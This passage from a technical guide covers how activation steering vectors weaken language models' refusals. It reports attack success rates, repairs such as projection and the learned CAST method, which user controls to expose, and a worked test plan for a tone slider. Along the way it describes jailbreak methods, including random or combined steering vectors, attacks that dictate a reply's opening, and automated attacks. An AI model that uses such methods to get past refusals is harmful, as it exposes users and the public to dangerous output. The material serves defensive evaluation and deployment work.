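| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% |

Overlap accounts for at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models with the attack that dictates the opening. The link is less consistent for plain requests, at 61% to 92%. Each percentage is based on only nine vectors, so one unusual vector could change it considerably. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from their vectors, the effect on attack success shrank but did not disappear.

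Korznikov and colleagues compared the refusal direction with the 30 features that had broken the most refusals on Llama 3.1 8B and found almost no overlap. The average cosine similarity was 0.027. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. They concluded that the features must interfere with refusals in a more complicated way.

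The two results can both be true, for three reasons.

First, the vectors were different. Li and colleagues used averaged differences for behaviours such as sycophancy. Some of these vectors overlapped with the refusal direction and others opposed it, whereas a random vector has almost no overlap by construction. Overlap can explain why one behaviour vector does more damage than another, even if it isn't the only cause of damage.

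Second, Korznikov and colleagues steered strongly, using vectors for Llama 3.1 8B that were 0.75 times as long as an average activation. With a similarity of 0.02, the part of the push along the refusal direction is only 0.75 × 0.02, or 1.5% of an average activation's length, so nearly all of the push is in other directions. A large push in an unrelated direction could disturb the later layers that produce a refusal. The rise in harmful answers at higher strengths on Llama fits this explanation. However, size can't fully explain the result, because general knowledge barely suffered and the secure-code vector of Cao and colleagues broke no refusals. The three studies measure strength on different scales, so their strengths can't be compared exactly.

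Third, the slope that Li and colleagues used can't detect damage that occurs in both directions. Suppose a vector raises the attack success rate from 4% to 9% whether it is added or subtracted. The slope is (9 − 9) ÷ 3 = 0, as if the vector had no effect. Random vectors should behave like this on average, since a direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn. The kind of damage that Korznikov and colleagues measured would therefore mostly not show up in Li and colleagues' slope.

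This reconciliation is plausible but untested. A direct test would steer one model with both kinds of vector at matched lengths and compare overlap with damage for every vector instead of only the worst 30.

More than one direction may also affect refusals, as the refusal cones in the previous section suggest. Li and Kasneci argue that the standard refusal direction is not necessarily the part of a vector that does the most harm. A feature that doesn't overlap with the standard direction could still overlap with another.

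Xiong and colleagues offer an explanation that fits either side. They compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of an answer. A vector that makes the model start with a JSON bracket or "Sure" makes it less likely to begin with a refusal, and the model tends to continue as it started. They also found that steering moved many harmful requests into the region where harmless ones lie. In a two-dimensional map of one model's activations, 58.2% crossed the boundary with the JSON vector and 60.8% with the compliance vector. These percentages are rough because such maps distort distances.

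In an audit, overlap with the refusal direction can flag a risky vector, but it can't show that a vector is safe. A vector that points clearly away from the refusal direction is suspect, and the operator can drop it before running the full test. A vector with almost no overlap still has to be tested on the harmful requests, because the "brand identity" feature would have passed a check of overlap alone.

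## Repairing a steering vector that weakens refusals

An operator whose steering vector fails the refusal tests can drop it and ask for the same behaviour in the prompt. If the vector works much better than a prompt, a repair may be worth trying. Repairs range from changing one number to retraining the model. Conditional steering, which applies the vector only to certain requests, can limit the damage but does not change the vector itself. After any repair, the operator has to check the intended behaviour as well as the refusals.

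### Lower strength, another layer or new examples

The easiest repair is to reduce the steering strength. Li and Kasneci measured attack success at several strengths for their self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility vectors. The table shows the increase in success rate over the unsteered model, in percentage points, averaged over the three vectors and seven attack scenarios (plain requests and six jailbreaks).

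| Strength | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5.2 | +8.2 | +2.0 |
| 1 | +10.5 | +17.8 | +11.0 |
| 1.5 | +14.2 | +25.6 | +23.9 |

Halving the strength from 1 to 0.5 removed about four fifths of the rise on Llama but only about half of it on the Qwen models. For some attacks, the remaining rise was much larger than average. At a strength of 0.5, a role-play jailbreak still succeeded 17.5 percentage points more often on Qwen2.5 14B than without steering.

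Lowering the strength also weakens the intended effect. Halving the strength halves the change added to the activations, but the behaviour may not change in proportion. Li and Kasneci scored the intended behaviour only at strengths of 1 and −1, so their results don't show how much of it remains at 0.5. An operator has to measure both the behaviour and the refusals at each strength, then keep the highest strength that passes.

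Moving the vector to a later layer may also help. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors on one plain harmful request, the model gave harmful answers most often with steering at layer 16, halfway through the network, and much less often at late layers. But moving the vector may weaken the intended behaviour too, because steering often works best near the middle. Li and Kasneci, for example, chose layer 13 of the same model for its strong effect on behaviour. The operator should recompute the vector at the new layer, because activations differ between layers.

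A third option that takes little work is to rebuild the vector from different examples. Xiong and colleagues added harmful prompts to the examples used to build their compliance vector. In a preliminary study, the new vector left the model less vulnerable than the original did, both to plain harmful requests and to jailbreaks that adapt to the model's answers. It also stayed useful on harmless requests. But a similar precaution did not stop Goyal and Daumé's steered models from becoming easier to jailbreak.

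### Subtracting the overlap with the refusal direction

If a vector weakens refusals because it points away from the refusal direction, the operator can remove that part of it by projection:

overlap = vector · refusal direction

repaired vector = vector − overlap × refusal direction

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the vector is (3, −4) and the refusal direction is (0, 1), the overlap is 3 × 0 + (−4) × 1 = −4, and the repaired vector is (3, −4) − (−4) × (0, 1) = (3, 0).

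Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (2, 5), where the second component makes the model refuse. Adding the original vector gives (5, 1), which removes most of the refusal signal. The repaired vector gives (5, 5) instead, so the refusal signal is unchanged.

The operator must apply the projection to the steering vector, not the activations. Projecting the activation would turn (2, 5) into (2, 0) and remove the refusal signal. The refusal direction must also have length 1. If the software stores it as (0, 2), the overlap comes out as −8 and the repaired vector as (3, 12), which pushes the model strongly towards refusing everything.

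Projection also shortens the vector, here from length 5 to 3. Li and Kasneci stretch the result back to the original length, which would give (5, 0). This helps preserve the intended behaviour, but it also strengthens any harmful part that the projection missed.

Li and colleagues tested projection without stretching on vectors for nine behaviours. The table shows how much steering changed attack success before and after the repair, in percentage points, averaged over all behaviours and strengths.

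| Model | Plain requests | Attack that dictates the opening | Attack that forbids refusal wording | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 → 3.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 → 1.2 | 2.8 → 2.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 → 3.5 | 5.6 → 4.7 | 4.3 → 3.8 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 → 2.4 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 8.2 → 6.2 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 → 2.5 | 20.6 → 17.4 | 15.6 → 12.6 | 20% |
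| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 → 1.8 | 12.7 → 10.2 | 17.9 → 14.5 | 19% |

At least three quarters of the change in attack success remained on every model after projection. The figures count rises and falls alike. Some vectors had made the models harder to attack, and projection removed part of that protection too, so the table doesn't show how much of the harm the repair undid. Li and colleagues did not measure how much of the intended behaviour survived.

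The refusal direction comes from harmful and harmless prompts and doesn't depend on the vector under repair, so the test didn't favour any of the nine vectors. But the two attacks were simple templates. Li and Kasneci later tried projection against a wider set that included automated attacks. It removed 13% of the average rise in attack success on Qwen2.5 7B, 15% on Llama 3.1 8B and 45% on Qwen2.5 14B. Li and Kasneci don't report how projection affected the intended behaviour either.

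### When projection cannot work

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much of the damage remained. Refusals may depend on several directions, and projection removes only one. Later layers may also turn the repaired vector's effect into a change along the refusal direction, even if the vector has no overlap with that direction at the layer where the software adds it.

A three-number example shows the first problem. Suppose the refusal direction is (0, 1, 0), but the steering vector (3, 0, −4) weakens refusals through its third number. Their overlap is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 + (−4) × 0 = 0, so the formula subtracts nothing and the vector stays just as harmful.

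Some real vectors come close to this. The most harmful sparse autoencoder feature that Korznikov and colleagues found had a cosine similarity of only 0.0052 with the refusal direction, so projection would shorten it by about 0.001%. They did not try the repair, but a vector that barely changes should break almost the same refusals. An operator can compute the similarity first and skip projection if it is close to zero.

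### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci use the same projection formula but search for the direction to remove. They call their method CAST (Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering). It is unrelated to Conditional Activation Steering, also abbreviated CAST.

The search starts from a random direction. At each step, the software removes the current direction from the steering vector, stretches the result back to the original length and runs the steered model on three kinds of prompt:

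- On harmful prompts, it measures how much less likely the usual refusal words have become than in the unsteered model. This is the safety loss.
- On prompts that bring out the intended behaviour, it measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those under the original vector. This is the effect loss.
- On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it measures how much more likely refusal words have become than in the unsteered model. This is the false-refusal loss.

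The safety loss adds up the following quantity for each refusal word, such as "sorry" or "cannot", and averages the total over the first four tokens of the answer:

p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p and q are the word's probabilities in the unsteered and steered models, respectively. If steering lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4, the result is 0.8 × ln 2, or about 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, the result is about −0.09. The loss can therefore fall below zero, and the search can make refusals stronger than they were before steering.

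The aim is to minimise the safety loss while keeping the other two losses within set limits. The software combines all three into one total:

total = safety loss + a × (effect loss − effect limit) + b × (false-refusal loss − false-refusal limit)

After each step, the weight *a* rises if the effect loss is above its limit and falls if the loss is below it, but *a* never goes below zero. The weight *b* is adjusted the same way for false refusals. Li and Kasneci set the false-refusal limit to 0 and the effect limit to 0.003 or 0.005, depending on the model.

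The search used 1,844 harmful prompts, some of them inside one of three jailbreak templates. It took about 90 minutes on one data-centre GPU for the 7B and 8B models and about two hours for the 14B model. Running the repaired vector takes no more compute than running the original.

### How well the learned repair works

The table shows attack success rates at a strength of 1. Each cell gives the average over the three vectors and seven attack scenarios, then the worst case.

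| Steering vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

The learned repair brought the average below that of the unsteered model on both Qwen models and to within 1 point of it on Llama. It also worked against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, three automated attacks not used in the search. On Llama, it cut the increase under AutoDAN, which generates natural-sounding jailbreak prompts, from 14.3 points to 0.1, and the increase under GCG from 12.4 to 1.9. Li and Kasneci don't specify whether they ran these attacks from scratch against each repaired model, which would be the harder test.

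The repaired vectors kept most of their intended effect. Li and Kasneci had a language model score answers from 0 to 10 for each behaviour, then compared how much the original and repaired vectors changed the score. The repaired vectors produced 105% of the original change on Qwen2.5 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5 14B. Adding the vector on Qwen2.5 14B gave the weakest result, about 75%.

The repair didn't make the models refuse noticeably more everyday requests. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose by at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model. But the repair didn't undo other kinds of damage. The original corrigibility vector lowered Llama's score on school maths problems by 6.8 points, and the repaired one lowered it by 6.7.

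Formatting vectors are probably closer to what most operators use. Li and Kasneci tested one that shortens answers on Qwen2.5 7B. The original vector raised average attack success by 8.0 points, while the repaired version lowered it by 12.3 points and shortened answers just as much.

### Where the learned repair falls short

The largest remaining problem was corrigibility on Llama at a strength of 1.5, where the attack that dictates the reply's opening still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering, down from 47.2 points with the original vector. Li and Kasneci report that no rise exceeded 5 points after the repair, but they averaged over the three behaviours. They ran the search on Llama only at strengths of 0.5 and −0.5. An operator who plans to steer more strongly should include the planned strength in both the search and the tests.

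A direction learned for one vector only partly repairs another. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions for their three behaviours on Qwen2.5 7B and removed the result from a sycophancy vector that was not used in the search. This reduced the increase in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself brought the attack success rate 5.5 points below that of the unsteered model. An operator with several vectors therefore needs a separate search for each.

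Safety and the intended behaviour can also conflict. The table shows what happened to a power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5 14B as Li and Kasneci loosened the effect limit. All figures are changes from the unsteered model.

| Vector | Attack success, points | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +9.9 | +1.64 |
| Repaired, limit 0.001 | −2.7 | +1.52 |
| Repaired, limit 0.005 | −3.4 | +0.98 |
| Repaired, limit 0.01 | −4.0 | +0.65 |

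The strictest limit kept 93% of the behaviour and still brought attack success below the starting level, so it is a sensible one to try first. Loosening it improved safety only a little and removed more than half of the effect.

Both limits are necessary. Without them, the search for Llama's corrigibility vector found a direction whose removal raised the model's refusal rate on harmless but dangerous-sounding questions by 50 points. Removing more directions didn't help much. For the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5 7B, removing two learned directions instead of one lowered attack success by a further 1.9 points but cut the vector's effect on behaviour by more than half.

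Li and Kasneci repaired only vectors made by averaging differences between examples. They did not try the method on random vectors, sparse autoencoder features or vectors taken from a retrained model. If steering strongly in almost any direction can disturb refusals, there may be no single harmful component to remove.

### Training the model to withstand steering

The most demanding repair, adversarial training, changes the model's weights, so only someone who can retrain the model can use it. It alternates between finding the small change that does the most damage and adjusting the weights so that the model behaves correctly despite that change. Latent adversarial training makes these changes to activations in the middle of the network instead of to the input, as the usual version does, so it can expose weaknesses without a prompt that triggers them.

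According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Casper and colleagues showed in 2024 that this makes models more robust to new kinds of attack and to trojans, which are harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model. A later variant aims the changes at particular harmful behaviours.

Searching for the most damaging change to a model's activations at every training step takes a lot of compute. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) instead proposes removing the refusal direction from the activations and training the model to stay safe anyway. To test whether this approximates the worst case, the researchers ran each prompt 100 times, 99 times with a random change and once with the refusal direction removed. They concluded that removing it comes close to the most damaging change. However, 99 random directions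 are a tiny sample of a space with thousands of dimensions, so more damaging changes may exist.

The shortcut may also miss the vectors that projection can't repair, because a model that has learned to refuse without its usual refusal direction isn't necessarily protected against features that barely overlap with that direction. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues suggested adversarial training against steering as a defence that researchers could develop, so an operator should treat it as unproven against ordinary steering vectors.

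Training a model to resist changes to its activations could make it respond less to useful steering vectors, such as one that controls formatting or one that the operator adds to strengthen refusals. Retraining also changes the model's activations, so the operator would have to recompute every steering vector and test it again on the new model.

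## Deciding which controls users may set

An operator who exposes no controls has less to test, but this can deny users a faster and less demanding way to work. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) built a writing tool with sliders that change a language model's activations. Sixteen people revised drafts with the sliders and with an ordinary chat box, both running Qwen3.5 4B. Tasks took 3.2 minutes on average with the sliders and 5.7 with the chat box, and the median rating for mental demand was 2 with the sliders and 5 with the chat box on a seven-point scale. Participants rated their success about equally with both, and they split evenly on which they would rather use for their own writing.

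The sliders saved effort, but the study doesn't show that they produced better text. An operator can ask what any control lets users do that the prompt box doesn't. A slider that inserts "use a warmer tone" into the prompt gives users nothing they couldn't type themselves, but one that adds a vector to the activations gives them a new kind of access to the model. Mallavarapu and Gu describe earlier tools whose sliders insert text into the prompt, and an operator who mainly wants convenience can start with that kind.

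### Five levels of exposure

An operator can choose among five levels:

- **None.** Users write prompts and the operator fixes everything else.
- **Presets.** Users pick one of a few complete configurations.
- **A bounded menu.** Users adjust several settings that the operator has tested, each within a limited range.
- **Free negative prompts and guidance scales.** Users write any text they want to avoid and choose how strongly guidance applies.
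- **Arbitrary vectors or weighted prompts.** Users choose the direction of the push as well as its strength.

Exposing no controls prevents only the damage that users could do through settings. Users can still try jailbreak prompts, and the operator's own steering can still weaken refusals, as the JSON vector did. The operator has to judge whether that protection is worth the lost convenience.

Presets give users some choice while keeping the number of configurations small. A writing service with three tones, three lengths and two levels of randomness has 18 combinations, so the operator can test them all. The results hold only for the model tested. For example, most of the Safe Latent Diffusion presets had almost no effect on Flux.1 dev. The operator also cannot determine by experiment which preset suits which audience.

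A bounded menu lets users make finer adjustments, but the number of combinations grows quickly: three sliders with five positions each give 125. Most published evidence concerns one vector at a time. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes deliberately combining several traits to create a model that harms people in conversation. An operator therefore can't assume a combination is safe just because each slider passed its own test.

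Free negative prompts let artists exclude things that might appear if the main prompt named them. But if the safety text shares the negative prompt slot, either the user's text or the guidance scale can defeat it, as the formula shows. Free negative prompts become acceptable once the safety text has its own term, but this is a judgement, because no test described so far combined Safe Latent Diffusion with a user's own negative prompt.

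The evidence against giving users control is strongest for arbitrary steering vectors. Korznikov and colleagues combined random vectors that had each made a model answer one harmful request it would otherwise refuse, then tested the combined vector on 99 other requests. On Falcon3 7B, it produced harmful answers 63.4% of the time, compared with 5.7% for ordinary random vectors. On Llama 3.1 70B the rate was 50.4%, about double that of random vectors, but on Qwen2.5 32B the combined vector produced harmful answers less often than random ones. The attack required only the ability to steer the model and read its answers, not access to its weights or token probabilities.

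Some interfaces give users this level of control without making it obvious. In DimSteer, users can type the name of a quality they want, and the software builds a vector for it. Five of the 16 participants did so. The new slider looks like any other, even though the user chose its direction and nobody has tested it.

DimSteer also finds new standard sliders for each prompt. It generates 30 answers, finds up to three directions along which their activations differ most, and has a language model name them. An operator can't audit these directions in advance because they don't exist until the user has written the prompt. If some of the 30 answers to a borderline request were refusals and others complied fully, refusal could be the main difference between them, and the software might offer the user a slider for it. The study used ordinary writing tasks, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

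### A decision for each control and user

The table applies these levels to a hosted service. "Vetted researcher" means someone the operator has approved to test the model in a separate, logged environment.

| Control | Public | Business customer | Vetted researcher | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's safety text | Can read it | Can read it and choose a stricter preset | Can switch it off | Formula for the risk, judgement for the limits |
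| Negative prompt | Any text, own slot, fixed strength | Any text, own slot, bounded strength | Unrestricted | Formula; combination untested |
| Guidance scale | Presets | Tested range | Full range | Tests on a few image models |
| Weighted prompts | No | Bounded number and weights, unless safety depends on concept erasure | Unrestricted | Tests on erased models |
| Temperature | A few choices | Tested range | Full range | Mostly judgement |
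| Logit bias, pre-filled answers | No | For a stated need | Yes | Formula and judgement |
| Token probabilities | No | Chosen token only; longer lists for a stated need | Full list | Misuse shown, safe length unknown |
| Tested steering slider | Fixed positions | Same positions, or fewer | Continuous range | Tests of single vectors |
| New vector or feature | No | Only after the operator tests it | Yes | Tests on several models |
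| Output filter | No | Can tighten it, or loosen it up to a limit | Can switch it off | Mostly judgement |

Business customers get more freedom because the operator knows who they are and can hold them to a contract. If they pass the extra settings on to their own users, that reason no longer holds, and the public column should apply.

Even if the safety text has its own guidance term, the operator has to test the whole range of guidance scales users can choose, including the highest.

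### Keeping user settings from undoing the operator's

Operators can help protect their safety term by keeping it separate from the user's slot, limiting the combined strength of user settings, applying the safety term last, keeping its sign fixed, and filtering the finished output independently. Each of these measures fails in some conditions.

A separate term stops a user's text from replacing the operator's, but the user can still push the other way. In the earlier example, the safety text contributed (0, 1) and the operator subtracted it at a strength of 4, which turned (7, 1) into (7, −3). Suppose the user's negative prompt describes the opposite of the safety text and contributes (0, −1). Subtracting that at a strength of 4 gives:

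(7, −3) − 4 × (0, −1) = (7, 1)

The protection is gone, even though the user did not change the operator's term. If the operator limits the user's strength to 1, the result is (7, −2), and most of the protection remains. Keeping the user's term separate from the operator's therefore works only if the user's strength is also limited.

The same applies to sliders. DimSteer multiplies each slider's vector by up to 1.5 times the length of the current activation and adds the results together. Mallavarapu and Gu describe no limit on the total. Three sliders at their maximum produce a push 1.5 × √3 ≈ 2.6 times as long as the activation if their vectors are at right angles, and 4.5 times as long if the vectors all point the same way.

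Korznikov and colleagues got Llama 3.1 8B to answer requests it would normally refuse by steering it with random vectors at only 0.75 times the average activation length. DimSteer is not directly comparable, since it uses a different model, steers at a later layer and changes only the token being generated. But Mallavarapu and Gu chose DimSteer's layer for visible changes, fluency and staying on task, and good results on those measures don't show that the model still refuses harmful requests.

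To cap the total, the software can shorten the combined push whenever it is too long:

capped push = push × (cap ÷ length of push)

Suppose a user sets warmth to 0.3 and formality to 0.4, and the two vectors are at right angles. The combined length is 0.5. With a cap of 0.4, the software multiplies both settings by 0.8, to 0.24 and 0.32. Moving one slider can therefore weaken another's effect. The operator can avoid this by giving each slider a range small enough that no combination exceeds the cap.

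This calculation should exclude the operator's vector. If the software shortened all the vectors together, a user could weaken a refusal vector by moving harmless sliders to their ends.

Applying the safety term last makes a difference when the safety rule responds to the current state, as an activation limit does. The order doesn't matter when the software only adds fixed terms. Suppose the operator raises any value below 2 to 2, and the user's slider subtracts 3. If the value starts at 1, applying the limit first raises it to 2, and the slider then lowers it to −1. Applying the slider first lowers it to −2, and the limit then raises it to 2.

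Inside a network, applying the operator's correction last also means adding it at the same layer as the user's vector or a later one, because a user's vector added at a later layer could undo it. But steering often works best near the middle of the network, so the final layer may be a poor place for the correction. It is better to restrict user vectors to the operator's layer or earlier ones. No experiment described here compares these orders, so the operator has to test how they affect refusals.

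To fix the sign, the server stores it and rejects any request that supplies one. The operator should also reject out-of-range values, since a decay above 1 reversed the push in Safe Latent Diffusion. The stored sign can itself be wrong. DimSteer finds directions whose sign is arbitrary, and a language model then assigns the label to one end. That may be good enough for "vividness", but an operator should confirm the sign of a refusal vector by checking that it increases refusals of harmful requests.

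An independent filter uses a model that the user's settings can't affect to check the finished text or picture. If steering led to harmful answers for 4.6% of harmful requests and the filter caught 90% of those answers, users would still receive harmful answers to 0.46% of harmful requests. The real figure could be higher, because disclaimers and fictional framing can mislead a judge and could mislead a filter too. The operator should therefore measure the filter's catch rate on output from the steered model.

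### The case for openness

Visible controls can show users changes they haven't thought of. All 16 participants in the DimSteer study said the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 said they would not have thought to request those changes in a prompt. The study was small and used short texts, but this benefit is a better argument for visible controls than the time they save, because telling users to put a change in the prompt doesn't help if they can't name it.

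However, the benefit may not depend on steering activations. In another test, eight people compared the names of DimSteer's controls with names that a commercial chatbot had suggested for the same prompts. They found 81% of DimSteer's names and 84% of the chatbot's useful, but DimSteer's more often named something they had not expected (29% against 17%). They saw only the names, without trying the sliders.

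A different argument for openness applies to models with public weights. Someone who wants to misuse steering can download the model, so restricting the hosted service stops only those who lack the skill or the hardware. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends judging risk against the tools that people already have, which partly supports this argument. But that comparison doesn't cover accidents. A customer who picks the "brand identity" feature for an advertising tool may break refusals unintentionally, and would not have downloaded the model to break them.

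Operators should publish the safety text because hidden suppression is itself a risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) lists freedom of expression and information among the areas where providers should look for serious risks. But publishing the text doesn't prove that the operator uses only that text. To check, an outsider would need to generate images from the same starting noise with the safety term on and off, so giving auditors access also protects against censorship.

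### What auditors need

Casper, Bucknall, Chan and co-authors (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send prompts and read outputs (black-box access) will miss too much. Access to weights and activations allows stronger attacks and closer study of the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access. It treats this as the minimum for any audit because the results show how the system behaves in practice, and it warns that overly broad access could expose trade secrets or help attackers.

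An auditor can answer different questions from each of the two positions. The auditor needs a tone slider and the finished answers to learn what a member of the public can do with the slider, but must be able to add vectors to learn whether an untested one would disable the model's refusals. An operator who plans to let customers supply their own vectors needs to know before launch whether one could do this.

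Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access more finely:

- **Black-box access** lets evaluators send prompts and read outputs. It can include the model's written reasoning and versions without safety training.
- **Grey-box access** adds token probabilities, the choice of sampling method, a view of some activations and retraining on the evaluator's own data.
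- **White-box access** lets evaluators change activations as well as see them, and retrain the model with their own measure of error.

By this classification, a public interface that accepts arbitrary steering vectors gives everyone a capability that the paper reserves for its deepest level of access. Temperature is harder to classify because Charnock and colleagues put sampling settings in the grey-box group, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that even basic black-box access should preferably include them.

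Developers can give auditors deeper access without handing over the weights, either through an API while the model stays on the developer's servers or in person at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and records of what each evaluator did. They think these safeguards can probably contain the added risk, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how grey-box access affects existing weaknesses as an unanswered question.

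Outside evaluators rarely get this much. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, many work through public APIs or short periods of access before release, and access to model internals remains very limited. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU code.

### Official guidance

The EU code gives outside evaluators the strongest support. After releasing a model, companies that sign the code must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safety measures. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they generally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, another part of the code provides for adequate evaluator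 access, such as access to activations, gradients and logits.

But the European Commission explains that the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A firm that adds a slider to a small open model is probably not one of them, but it can still use the code's examples of safety measures, such as filtering inputs and outputs, or limiting an API to vetted users at first and widening access as evidence comes in.

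The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidelines suggest limiting high-risk features to users who are less likely to misuse them, and giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards. They also advise developers to find the lowest level of access at which a red team, a group hired to attack the system, reaches its goal. The January 2025 version is a draft that NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* opened for public comment.

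Operators can apply that last idea to settings by having the red team attack first with prompts alone, then with the presets, then with the whole menu. If the attack succeeds only with the whole menu, the operator knows that the additional settings caused the problem. The draft also recommends a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after release.

Neither document gives a safe guidance scale or steering strength, and a universal value would make little sense. *FleetPilot* (2026) describes the layer, the tokens steered and the strength as design choices rather than universal constants.

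### Worked example: a tone slider

Suppose a firm runs a writing assistant on an open model and wants to offer users a slider from "formal" to "warm". Tone is a reasonable choice for steering. *What Can We Actually Steer* (2025) found steering powerful for regulating mood but unreliable for constraints on facts or identity, so users could not rely on a slider for "accuracy".

The firm first builds a version that only changes the prompt, and it can stop there if that works well enough. If the prompt version is too coarse, the firm computes a vector from examples of warm and formal writing, uses the same vector for everyone, and keeps it on the server.

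**Choosing the range.** The firm measures strength as a fraction of the average activation length and tries a series of values. Suppose readers start to notice the change at 0.1 and the writing gets worse above 0.5. The firm offers only the range users need, with five positions at −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. It doesn't go up to 0.5 because writing quality is a poor guide to safety, just as general knowledge was in the tests of random vectors. It also tests ±0.3 as a margin of safety.

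Fixed positions are better than a continuous slider because the firm can test every one, in both the warm and formal directions. The warm end could make the model more agreeable and easier to jailbreak, while the formal end could make it refuse more harmless requests.

**Testing each position.** Before testing, the firm writes down what would count as a pass. The limits below are judgements, and a firm serving children might choose stricter ones.

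| Test at each position | Number of prompts | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 300 | No harmful answer unless the unsteered model also gives one |
| Harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts | 2,500 | Harmful answers rise by at most 2 points |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 500 | Refusals rise by at most 3 points |
| Ordinary writing tasks | 200 | Readers notice the tone and find no loss of quality |

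The jailbreak test follows Goyal and Daumé, who put each of 100 harmful requests inside 25 jailbreak prompts. If about 45% of these succeed without steering, as they did on Llama 3.1 8B, chance can shift the measured difference between success rates with and without steering by almost 3 percentage points either way. A true rise of nearly 5 points could therefore be measured as a rise of only 2. The uncertainty is probably greater, because answers to the same request tend to be similar.

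Users can also move the slider and try again. If each position gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests, and the failures are independent, someone who tries all five positions will get at least one harmful answer for 4.9% of requests. The firm should therefore also report how many requests produced a harmful answer at one or more positions.

**Testing combinations.** The assistant has five slider positions, three length settings, two temperatures and two system prompts, which makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 combinations. The firm runs 100 harmful requests through each (6,000 answers in total) and picks the five worst combinations. It then tests those five with 300 new requests each, because some will have looked bad by chance. The first round is too small to detect rare failures, but it should reveal a combination that badly weakens refusals.

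The firm also needs to test with attacks that adapt to the steered model, such as TAP, which tries many rewordings of a request and drops the unpromising ones. When Xiong and colleagues tried TAP on Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 20% of 50 requests without steering, 26% with the JSON vector and 34% with the compliance vector. Users of this slider can also change the steering, which the attacker in that test couldn't do, so the firm's red team must be able to choose the slider position and every other public setting while it rewrites its prompts.

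If the slider fails, the firm halves the range to ±0.1 and repeats the tests with new requests. If it fails again, the firm drops the vector and releases the prompt version. Without this limit, the firm could keep making small changes until a bad slider passed by luck. A slider that gives harmful answers to 1% of plain requests has a 5% chance of passing one test of 300 requests, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five such tests.

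In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), only one participant understood how a steering slider changed the model's activations. Others thought it retrained the model or edited its weights. Users of a tone slider don't need to know how it works, but they need to see what it changes. DimSteer's 16 participants gave a median rating of just 4.5 out of 7 to the statement that the sliders changed only what their labels described. Thirteen of them used a view that highlighted the changes in the text. The firm should include that view and a reset button.

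**Deciding what to log.** For each request, the firm records the slider position, the other settings, the versions of the model and vector, whether the model refused, and whether the filter flagged the request or answer. It keeps the text of a request or answer only if the filter flagged it, and deletes that text after a fixed period. People read only what automated checks flag, a practice the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends partly for privacy.

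The firm can use the log to find problems that the tests missed. Suppose the filter normally flags 0.2% of answers at the centre position, and users send 50,000 requests a month at the warmest one. The firm would expect about 100 flagged answers there. Random variation would usually keep the number between 80 and 120, so the firm should investigate if it sees 150. The slider might not be the cause, because people who choose a warm tone may make different requests. To check, the firm runs the flagged requests again at the centre position. If the harmful answers mostly disappear, the vector is the likely cause.

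Someone who sends the same refused request at every setting of a control may be looking for one where the model will comply. The firm can limit how often an account does this, but a person should review the activity before the account is closed, because a writer comparing tones would leave a similar pattern.

**Deciding when to withdraw it.** The firm sets the strength to zero for everyone if:

- repeated runs show that the vector causes seriously harmful answers
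- the number of flagged answers rises sharply and the firm can't explain why within a few days
- someone publishes a jailbreak that works much better with the slider than without it
- the model, vector, layer or strength changes, until the new version passes the full set of tests

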